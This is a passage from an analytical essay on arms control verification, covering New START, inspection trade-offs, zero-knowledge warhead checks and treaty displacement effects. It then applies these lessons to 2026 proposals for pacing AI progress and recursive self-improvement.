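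Critics in the United States thought the inspections were too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* called them "Potemkin village verification" and quoted John Bolton, a former arms control official, on the loss of START I's monitoring at missile factories. That loss made it harder to tell whether Russia was storing extra missiles. But stored missiles don't count as deployed, and satellites had a good chance of spotting the work needed to mount large numbers of them.

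### How the treaty ended

The two governments stopped inspections in early 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. They still agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years, and went on exchanging data and notifications. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally refused to admit inspectors, complaining that its own lacked equal access to American sites. It then called off a November meeting of the treaty's joint commission. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach of the treaty for refusing inspections, the Arms Control Association reported.

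President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. He said Russia couldn't let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in response. Both countries continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

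In the State Department's report to Congress for 2024, American officials had high confidence, even without the treaty's data, that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But Russia had been close to the 1,550 limit when it last reported, and they thought it might have slightly exceeded that number during parts of the year. According to the report, some uncertainty about the exact number would have remained even with inspections and data.

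In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. President Donald Trump never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said his experts should work on a new one. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that an extension would not have helped the United States because New START covered neither China nor Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

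It isn't clear whether the two sides reached any informal understanding. *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast by the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026), mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When asked whether the two countries had agreed to stick to the old terms during negotiations, the White House spokeswoman said "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). The two countries did agree to restore high-level military contact, which had lapsed in 2021.

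Both countries have warheads in storage and room for them on missiles they already deploy. In NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warned that each might start adding hundreds out of fear that the other was doing so. That would resemble the old missile gap, but satellites would help much less because the added warheads would be inside missiles already in place.

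Talks had not begun by late November 2026. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. On 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the declaration might be a starting point but he saw no reason to expect negotiations soon, the Spanish broadcaster RTVE reported in *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

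### Did verification cause restraint?

Sceptics of arms control read this history as evidence that verification follows good relations and does little to create them. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control "works best when needed least". The argument is that hostile states can't agree on limits or won't comply with them, while friendly states can agree but have no use for them. Trachtenberg also quotes Ronald Reagan's line that countries are armed because they mistrust each other, not the other way round. Trachtenberg thinks that Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, and that openness about weapons will not change that.

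On-site inspection is the best evidence for his argument. The Soviet Union refused it for four decades and accepted it only after Gorbachev came to power and wanted a different relationship with the West. Inspections didn't cause that change, and nine years of inspections under New START didn't prevent relations from collapsing. Putin said in 2023 that the earlier treaties belonged to a climate of trust that no longer existed.

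But the history of satellite verification fits Gray's remark less well. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I while American forces were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Relations had improved somewhat, but the two sides were still adversaries with opposed aims, and the agreement depended on each side using its own instruments to monitor the other. New START inspections continued after 2014, when trust was already low. Rivals with opposed aims can still share an interest in avoiding a costly build-up. In the repeated game described earlier, even rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can keep an agreement if each expects to catch the other cheating.

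Trachtenberg answers that they did cheat. He also argues that the Soviet Union's greatest build-up of weapons able to destroy American missiles came after the ABM Treaty, which American officials had hoped would discourage such a build-up. The violations at Krasnoyarsk and under the INF Treaty were real and serious. The build-up is weaker evidence against verification, because the Interim Agreement froze launchers but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, which the United States had begun to do first. Satellites could confirm that the Soviet Union kept to the silo limits, but those limits didn't prevent the build-up.

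*No Losers* gives a less one-sided account, in which political relations and arms restraint strengthen each other. Perkovich sees cheating as illegitimate, but also as a possible sign that the military balance has shifted since the signing and one side no longer benefits from the agreement. He adds that the United States has tended to leave agreements, whereas Russia has tended to cheat on them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 while Russia was complying. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that states also negotiate limits to gain an advantage, so even a well-verified treaty isn't proof that they have become more cooperative.

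It is also possible that both sides would have kept to the verified limits anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) reports that critics of New START made this argument in 2010, saying that Russia would probably reduce its forces with or without a treaty. They may well have been right about missiles and bombers, since Russia had only 527 deployed in 2018, far below the limit of 700. But Russia declared 1,444 warheads that year and 1,474 in 2022, close enough to the limit of 1,550 for it to have made a difference, and its missiles had room for more.

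Russia's apparent restraint after 2023 can support either view. If it stayed at or near the limit for at least two years without inspections, it may never have wanted many more warheads, or it may have held back because it expected the United States to match any large increase that satellites or spies revealed. The record shows at most that verification let two governments with little trust in each other keep limits that both still found useful. Verification gave neither government a way to make the other keep admitting inspectors.

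## When inspection reveals too much

An inspector who visits a missile base to count warheads also sees where the guards stand and which other weapons are nearby. New START limited this exposure with covers over the warheads and narrow inspection rules, but many rivals never agree on terms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency–security trade-off: inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets a rival can exploit.

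They start from the waste of arming. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of the world's output. If two rivals each buy a hundred tanks, their relative strength stays roughly the same and both have spent the money. Even if arming would let one of them gain something from the other, the other could concede it in negotiations, and both would save the cost.

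Scholars usually explain the lack of such deals by the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove this fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it likes. A state that cheats under full inspection gains no more than it would by arming without a deal, because its rival responds just as quickly in both cases. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states keep inspectors out.

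### A floor and a ceiling for openness

In their model, two states, a host and an inspecting state, bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. In each period, the host can secretly spend k on an arms programme that succeeds with probability λ. The inspecting state can attack, build up its own forces, or make concessions in return for the host's restraint. It notices a success at once, and has probability q of noticing an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Spies and satellites can detect some attempts without inspectors, and admitting inspectors raises q.

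The host keeps the deal if

δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here δ is again the weight on next period's payoffs. S is the two states' combined gain from the deal compared with the punishment for breaking it, and G is the host's gain from new weapons compared with being punished. The left-hand side is the chance that the inspecting state detects cheating, multiplied by the largest reward it could then withdraw, and the right-hand side is the host's expected gain from cheating. The condition sets a minimum for q, and this minimum is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would change the balance of power a great deal.

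The inspecting state also has to keep the deal. It could use what its inspectors learn to attack, or to arm more effectively, while the host could expel the inspectors and start arming. Peace must be worth enough to satisfy both:

1 + δA + H ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

A is the inspecting state's payoff from a conflict that begins while the host is open, and H is the host's payoff from shutting out inspectors and arming. The stakes in each period are worth 1, so the right-hand side is the value of lasting peace. The 1 on the left is the value of the current period, which passes before either side can act. Since A rises as inspectors learn more, this condition puts an upper limit on q.

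Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes lasting peace worth 10. An arms programme lowers the host's payoff by 0.3 per period and has a 20 percent chance of success. In a conflict, the inspecting state would get 5 and the host would get 4, or 7.5 if it had armed first. With these payoffs, the two states end up in conflict unless they make a deal. Satellites and spies alone give a q of 10 percent. If inspectors learned only whether the host was complying, a q of 21 percent would be enough.

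| Shift in conflict payoff, from host to inspecting state, per extra 10 points of detection | Floor for q | Ceiling for q | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 73% | Yes, at any level in between |
| 0.3 | 53% | 31% | No |

The floor rises with the exposure because a host in a weaker position has more to gain from new weapons. When the floor is above the ceiling, any inspection that would reassure one state is too dangerous for the other. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm. In that version, a severe trade-off for either state can prevent a mutual deal.

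### Three attempts at arms control

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, relying largely on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspections to protect himself. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him safe.

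Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. This is good evidence that he obstructed the visits to protect the regime. Koblentz found nothing to support the older explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

The evidence doesn't show that the trade-off caused the war. Coe and Vaynman believe that full access would have satisfied Washington, and point out that an American-led survey established the truth after the invasion. But the surveyors worked in a country whose government had already fallen. American officials also took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Each side in the model knows the other's payoffs, so the model leaves out this misunderstanding, which may have mattered as much as the trade-off.

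Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty thought it "clearly unnecessary" to send inspectors to check numbers of ships or sizes of guns. The Washington and London naval treaties did not provide for inspections. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. The Allies had inspected German forces under the Treaty of Versailles, and British and French officials thought this had worked, although Germany was secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union by the mid-1920s.

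Britain would not accept such inspections itself. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Secrecy therefore mattered to both governments, but the model fits imperfectly because British ministers were worried largely about an ally. They feared that if France discovered how weak Britain was, it would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. It is also unclear whether inspections would have produced a wider agreement, because France wanted Germany to stay militarily inferior and Germany wanted equality.

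During the Cold War, both superpowers recognised the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but increase the risk of revealing sensitive American information. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. As a treaty came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors might use the same right to learn about stealth technology and advanced radar, and the CIA recommended giving up on-site inspection altogether.

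The negotiators agreed to give inspectors less access and a better instrument. For the factory at Votkinsk, American engineers designed a scanner that measured a missile's second stage through the closed canister. Inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from the similar missile the factory was allowed to make, without seeing how that missile worked. The Soviet side later complained that the images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed, according to the documents in Coe and Vaynman's appendix.

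Soviet leaders had also decided by then that they had less to hide. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. As Egel and Vaynman (2021) write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, the trade-off depends on what each side thinks it must keep secret, and that can change.

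This makes the theory harder to test. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe a trade-off was mainly by what officials said about it. Gorbachev's government came to see the trade-off as mild while it was seeking better relations with the West, so wanting a treaty may have changed how it viewed the secrets, rather than the other way round. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

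### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the trade-off to two features of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on factors such as the technology's size, how it is made, where states deploy it and how fast they can convert it. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, because they have to look more closely to tell the uses apart. The second feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspections reveal more about a state's other activities, so the state can safely allow less access.

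Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft, tanks (16 cases) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Deals possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | "Dead zone", where deals fail: cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970 (5 cases) |

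Long-range missiles moved into the most favourable category. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart, and SALT I followed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had become easier to distinguish. Both changes happened within a few years, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

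By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators often asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The administration was also planning missile defences in space by then, which gave it another reason to avoid limits.

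It is hard to tell from outside whether nuclear technology is civilian or military, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal civilian nuclear know-how. They raised no wider military objection, and recognised that inspections would help convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons accepted inspections of their nuclear plants.

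The predictions for the two categories with "modest" prospects are hard to prove wrong. Vaynman and Volpe count both the nuclear inspections and the failed missile freeze of 1964 as support for the same hypothesis, because they expect a serious problem that can often be overcome. They also did the classifying themselves, and only two cases fall in the most favourable category. The prediction for the dead zone is clearer, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the one apparent exception to it.

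### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969, so it gave up little by accepting a ban without verification.

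The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in an ostensibly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

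Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because states could agree only on a ban that nobody could verify. That is reasonable, but it means that rivals in the dead zone can still sign a treaty if they care little about the weapon or don't expect to keep their word.

The Soviet programme might have persuaded other governments to demand inspections. But in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring, primarily to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history of the programme that Coe and Vaynman cite. Biodefence is particularly awkward to inspect because a laboratory that develops vaccines against a weapon may need to grow the same organisms, and its records show which diseases the country can't yet defend against.

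From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare important sites and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said the protocol would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Their objections match the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal too little to verify compliance but enough to threaten security. Negotiators had already weakened the inspections to protect companies, which made cheating harder to detect.

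Several of America's European allies supported the protocol despite having large drug industries. They faced similar technology but judged the risks differently, so the nature of biotechnology can't fully explain why the protocol failed.

### Proving compliance without showing everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with a similar problem through managed access, which lets the host control what inspectors see on site. If another member accuses the host of hiding weapons, the host must admit inspectors but may cover equipment, remove papers and switch off computers. It can also limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present, or let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way.

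Such limits also make violations harder to detect. If a host hides banned work in one of 20 buildings and inspectors may choose five, they have a 25 percent chance of including the right one. It is uncertain how well managed access would work in a serious dispute, since no member requested one of these challenge inspections in the convention's first 25 years.

States can also give the job of inspection to a third party that reports only whether the host is complying. Both sides then have to believe that the third party will report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq made it hard to believe that a third party would keep secrets.

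An information barrier replaces the human observer with a machine that measures an object, compares the result with a standard and shows only a green or red light. This suits warheads, because their radiation reveals details of their design. But the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the light, and the host has to be sure that the machine isn't secretly storing its measurements. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection equipment more complicated and harder to certify.

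### Comparing warheads without seeing them

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) adapts this idea to show, without measuring anything secret, that a warhead awaiting dismantlement matches a reference warhead, such as one that inspectors have picked from a missile in service.

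A beam of neutrons passes through a warhead and leaves a shadow image on an array of detectors behind it. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so anyone can read the detector by counting bubbles.

1. **The host prepares negatives.** Out of the inspectors' sight, the host loads two identical arrays with bubbles in the reverse pattern of the warhead's image. With a target of 5,000 bubbles per detector, it puts 4,000 where it expects the warhead to let 1,000 neutrons register, and 1,500 where it expects 3,500.
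2. **The inspectors choose.** They decide at random which array goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
3. **The beam adds the positives.** Both warheads get the same exposure to neutrons.
4. **The inspectors count.** If the warheads match, every detector behind both of them shows about 5,000 bubbles.

The inspectors see the same flat result whatever the warhead's design. Even the random variation, about 71 bubbles either way, depends only on the total. If the host has removed some metal from the test warhead and a detector registers 1,300 neutrons instead of 1,000, it shows 5,300 bubbles instead of 5,000, far outside the usual variation.

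The random choice stops the host from tailoring a negative to a fake warhead. If the host prepares one array to suit the real warhead and one to suit the fake, the inspectors have an even chance of swapping them, and then neither result is flat. If it prepares both arrays to suit the fake, the test on the reference warhead always reveals the cheating. A cheating host therefore passes one round at most half the time, and five rounds about 3 percent of the time. Glaser (2015) gives the inspectors' confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

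Even in principle, the method cannot show that a warhead is genuine if the reference warhead is a fake. Secrecy also depends on the host preparing its negatives correctly, because any mismatch leaves a partial image of the difference. Slight differences between genuine warheads could cause the same leak. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), which proposes a related method, calls for further study of these differences.

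The results published in 2014 came from computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a working version with real neutrons and bubble detectors, but the objects tested were arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. The detectors contain no electronics for the host to tamper with or the inspectors to use for snooping.

High-energy neutrons also make it hard to distinguish between uranium isotopes, so a host might replace weapons-grade uranium with a cheaper kind. Other groups have worked on methods that respond to particular isotopes, including the one in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). None of these tests used a real warhead.

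### When the race is the greater danger

All these methods try to reduce what inspection exposes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that states should also be willing to expose more when the race itself threatens everyone. They are responding to Vaynman and Volpe, who expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike and will be used throughout armies and economies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments focus on how rivals use AI instead of what they build, although governments could then respond to a violation only after the harm is done.

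Katzke and Futerman accept the forecast for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect that building superintelligence would require enormous data centres that satellites could spot, and no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. A state could further limit what inspection exposes by keeping the computers used for this project separate from those that run its military AI. They concede that a project would be harder to detect if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

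They add that avoiding the race is worth so much that states would probably accept a fairly high risk of revealing secrets. Coe and Vaynman's two conditions partly support this. If racing is more dangerous, both sides gain more from keeping a deal, so the deal needs less transparency to hold. The inspecting state also gains less by exploiting what it learns, so the other state can safely reveal more.

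But the argument rests on their earlier premise that a decisive military advantage makes mutual restraint better than victory. For a government that thinks it can control superintelligence, that advantage makes victory more attractive. The larger the advantage, the more a rival could gain by cheating, so the government would need stricter inspection. The rival's technical secrets would also be worth more, which would give the government more reason to misuse what its inspectors found and reduce how much inspection the rival could safely accept.

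## Limiting what can be counted

Rivals that won't admit inspectors can still agree to limit something they can see from outside, if it is a good enough proxy for what they fear. Navies have counted battleships for this reason, and nuclear powers have counted missile silos. Such limits have often held, but the rivals have then put money and engineers into whatever the agreement didn't limit.

### Three treaties and what they left out

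In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller and faster, but no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches. Navies soon treated that maximum as the standard size. Talks on capping the number of cruisers failed in 1927. In 1930 the three largest navies capped cruisers with eight-inch guns, and Japan and the United States turned to big cruisers with fifteen smaller guns.

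The nuclear powers tried to ban all nuclear tests, but they left out underground ones because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion shows up mainly as a tremor, and in the early 1960s seismologists couldn't reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering no more than three. That August the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests if the debris stayed inside the testing country's borders.

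In the SALT I talks, negotiators discussed missiles with multiple warheads before they settled on counting launchers. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on these missiles, verified by on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union wouldn't accept. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on making and deploying them that still allowed flight tests, but the United States saw no way to verify it. Neither government pushed hard, and the 1972 agreement didn't mention warheads.

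| Treaty | What it limited | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Battleships and battlecruisers: 15 under construction in the United States alone in 1921; 2 started by the three largest navies from the treaty to the end of 1936 | Modern cruisers with eight-inch guns in the five navies: none in 1922; 59 built by 1939 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | American and Soviet tests above ground or under water: about 430 by the end of 1962; none from 1964 | American and Soviet underground tests: about 90 by the end of 1962; nearly 1,180 from 1964 to 1992 |
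| SALT I, 1972 | American missile launchers: 1,710 in 1972; 1,710 in 1979 | Long-range warheads and bombs, 1972 to 1979: about 5,700 to 9,200 (American); about 2,500 to 5,000 (Soviet) |

The limits didn't necessarily cause the increases in the last column. The United States put its first multiple warheads into service in 1970, two years before SALT I, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. It had also moved many of its tests underground before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Washington treaty is the clearest case of displacement, because navies built right up to a ceiling the treaty had set.

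### Why effort moves, and how much

A simple model shows when a limit shifts competition elsewhere. Suppose two rivals each choose an amount x of something countable and an amount y of a substitute that nobody can count. A unit of x adds 1 to a side's strength and a unit of y adds k. Each unit of strength, compared with the rival's, is worth v. The cost is x²/2 + y²/2 + cxy, where c runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the two draw on the same money, engineers and factories. Each side adds more of the substitute until the cost of another unit, y + cx, equals its value, kv. So

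y = kv − cx.

If an agreement lowers x by one unit, each side raises the substitute, y, by c units. With v = 10, k = 0.8 and c = 0.5, each rival freely chooses 8 units of x and 4 of y. A verified cap of 4 on x raises y to 6, so the increase in y offsets half of the cut in x. Both sides still gain, because neither falls behind and each side's costs drop from 56 to 38. If c were 0, the cap would not change y. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in 1991, in which employers who reward only measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest of the job.

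A cap that saves money can still increase total danger. If a unit of the substitute is D times as dangerous as a unit of the limited thing, the cap reduces total danger only when c × D is below 1. In the example, the cap increases total danger if the substitute is more than twice as dangerous per unit.

By this test the Partial Test Ban Treaty was clearly worth having. Underground tests release far less radiation into the air, and people's average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and later fell by more than 90 percent, even though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons. The Washington treaty also did well for a time. A British eight-inch-gun cruiser cost about £2 million, compared with about £7.5 million for the battleship Nelson. American naval spending fell by about half between 1921 and 1923, although demobilisation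 after the First World War accounted for some of the fall.

SALT I is a harder case because the substitute, putting more warheads on each missile, was more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the other side's silos. With ten per missile, 200 missiles could destroy all 1,000 silos, so in a crisis each side would have a strong reason to fire first. Without the launcher limits, though, both sides might have built more launchers and put multiple warheads on those too.

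A partial limit is also more valuable if the rivals can later extend it to the substitute. The SALT II treaty of 1979 capped launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, and counted every missile of a type that had been tested in flight with several warheads as if it carried them. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both governments largely observed it until 1986. Inspectors only began counting the actual warheads on each missile under New START in 2011, 39 years after SALT I. AI companies that expect their systems to change within months can't wait that long for a second agreement.

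### Proposals to pace AI

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that this process had drastically sped up AI progress since about that summer. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer.

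Amodei did not propose to stop training models. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* points out that he also set no timetable, no limit on compute (the hardware and operations used to train or run AI) and no common measure of how much each company should slow down. His most definite commitment was to admit outside evaluators.

Amodei described four levels of cooperation with China, according to Aditya Sinha's column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express. They range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Diario TI also lists mandatory tests for biological and cyber risks among the options short of a pause. Amodei considered a worldwide pause hard to verify and unlikely soon. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026)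 reports that he compared the speed limit to the SALT agreements and judged it only just possible. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Sinha objects that SALT limited missiles, which a satellite can count, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Sinha adds that Amodei concedes in his essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable", but not that the third level needs a way to measure that rate, which nobody has built. A cap on training compute, for example, is gameable because it gives developers more reason to look for methods that get better results from the same amount, and those methods are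 much harder to see than a data centre.

Even people with good access to the companies disagree about how fast AI is currently advancing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend. As of August 2026, however, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that nobody can measure the frontier.

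### Thresholds that redirect effort

IFP has proposed its own version of pacing. Analysts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute out of that research. Those resources could go to serving customers, building new applications, making AI models safer, or making society better able to withstand attacks.

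Unlike Amodei's speed limit, IFP's rule applies only if a specified danger appears, and it might still let AI improve much faster than it does today. IFP also plans for displacement, accepting that resources will move when a limit binds and trying to choose where they go. In the model above, this means steering each side towards a substitute with a low D.

The plan still depends on distinguishing permitted uses from restricted ones. A company could describe work on more reliable AI agents as safety research, then use those agents to speed up the research it was supposed to cut back. IFP leaves the numbers for its thresholds to later analysis. Most of its 23 recommendations are preparations, such as improving government expertise and developing methods for checking how companies use compute. That order is reasonable, but until the thresholds are set, no company can know what would count as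 crossing one.

### A waiting period between generations

In November, Amodei proposed a limit that is easier to count. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the delay over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt and that Amodei wants Congress to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

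A waiting period slows a fast process much more than a slow one. If the newest model takes T days to produce its successor, a wait of w days reduces the number of generations per year by the fraction w/(T + w).

| Working time per generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% fewer | 25% fewer | 33% fewer |
| 30 days | 32% fewer | 67% fewer | 75% fewer |
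| 7 days | 67% fewer | 90% fewer | 93% fewer |

These are upper limits, since people and older models can continue the research during the wait. However fast AI becomes, a company that waits 90 days before putting each new model to work on its successor can do this only about four times a year. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

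But the rule counts generations, not how much each one improves, much as SALT I counted launchers and not warheads. A company that can use only four new models a year has more reason to make each a bigger advance, which may be worse for safety if large jumps bring more surprises. Anthropic's rule also covers only new models that advance the frontier, so a developer might still improve an existing model in many small steps, or give it better tools and more compute. An evaluator inside the company could check when a model finished training and when researchers first used it, but a rival government could not see either date.

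### A ceiling on prediction error

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the models themselves. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have 1. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the logarithm of this number for the company's models, measured on its internal code.

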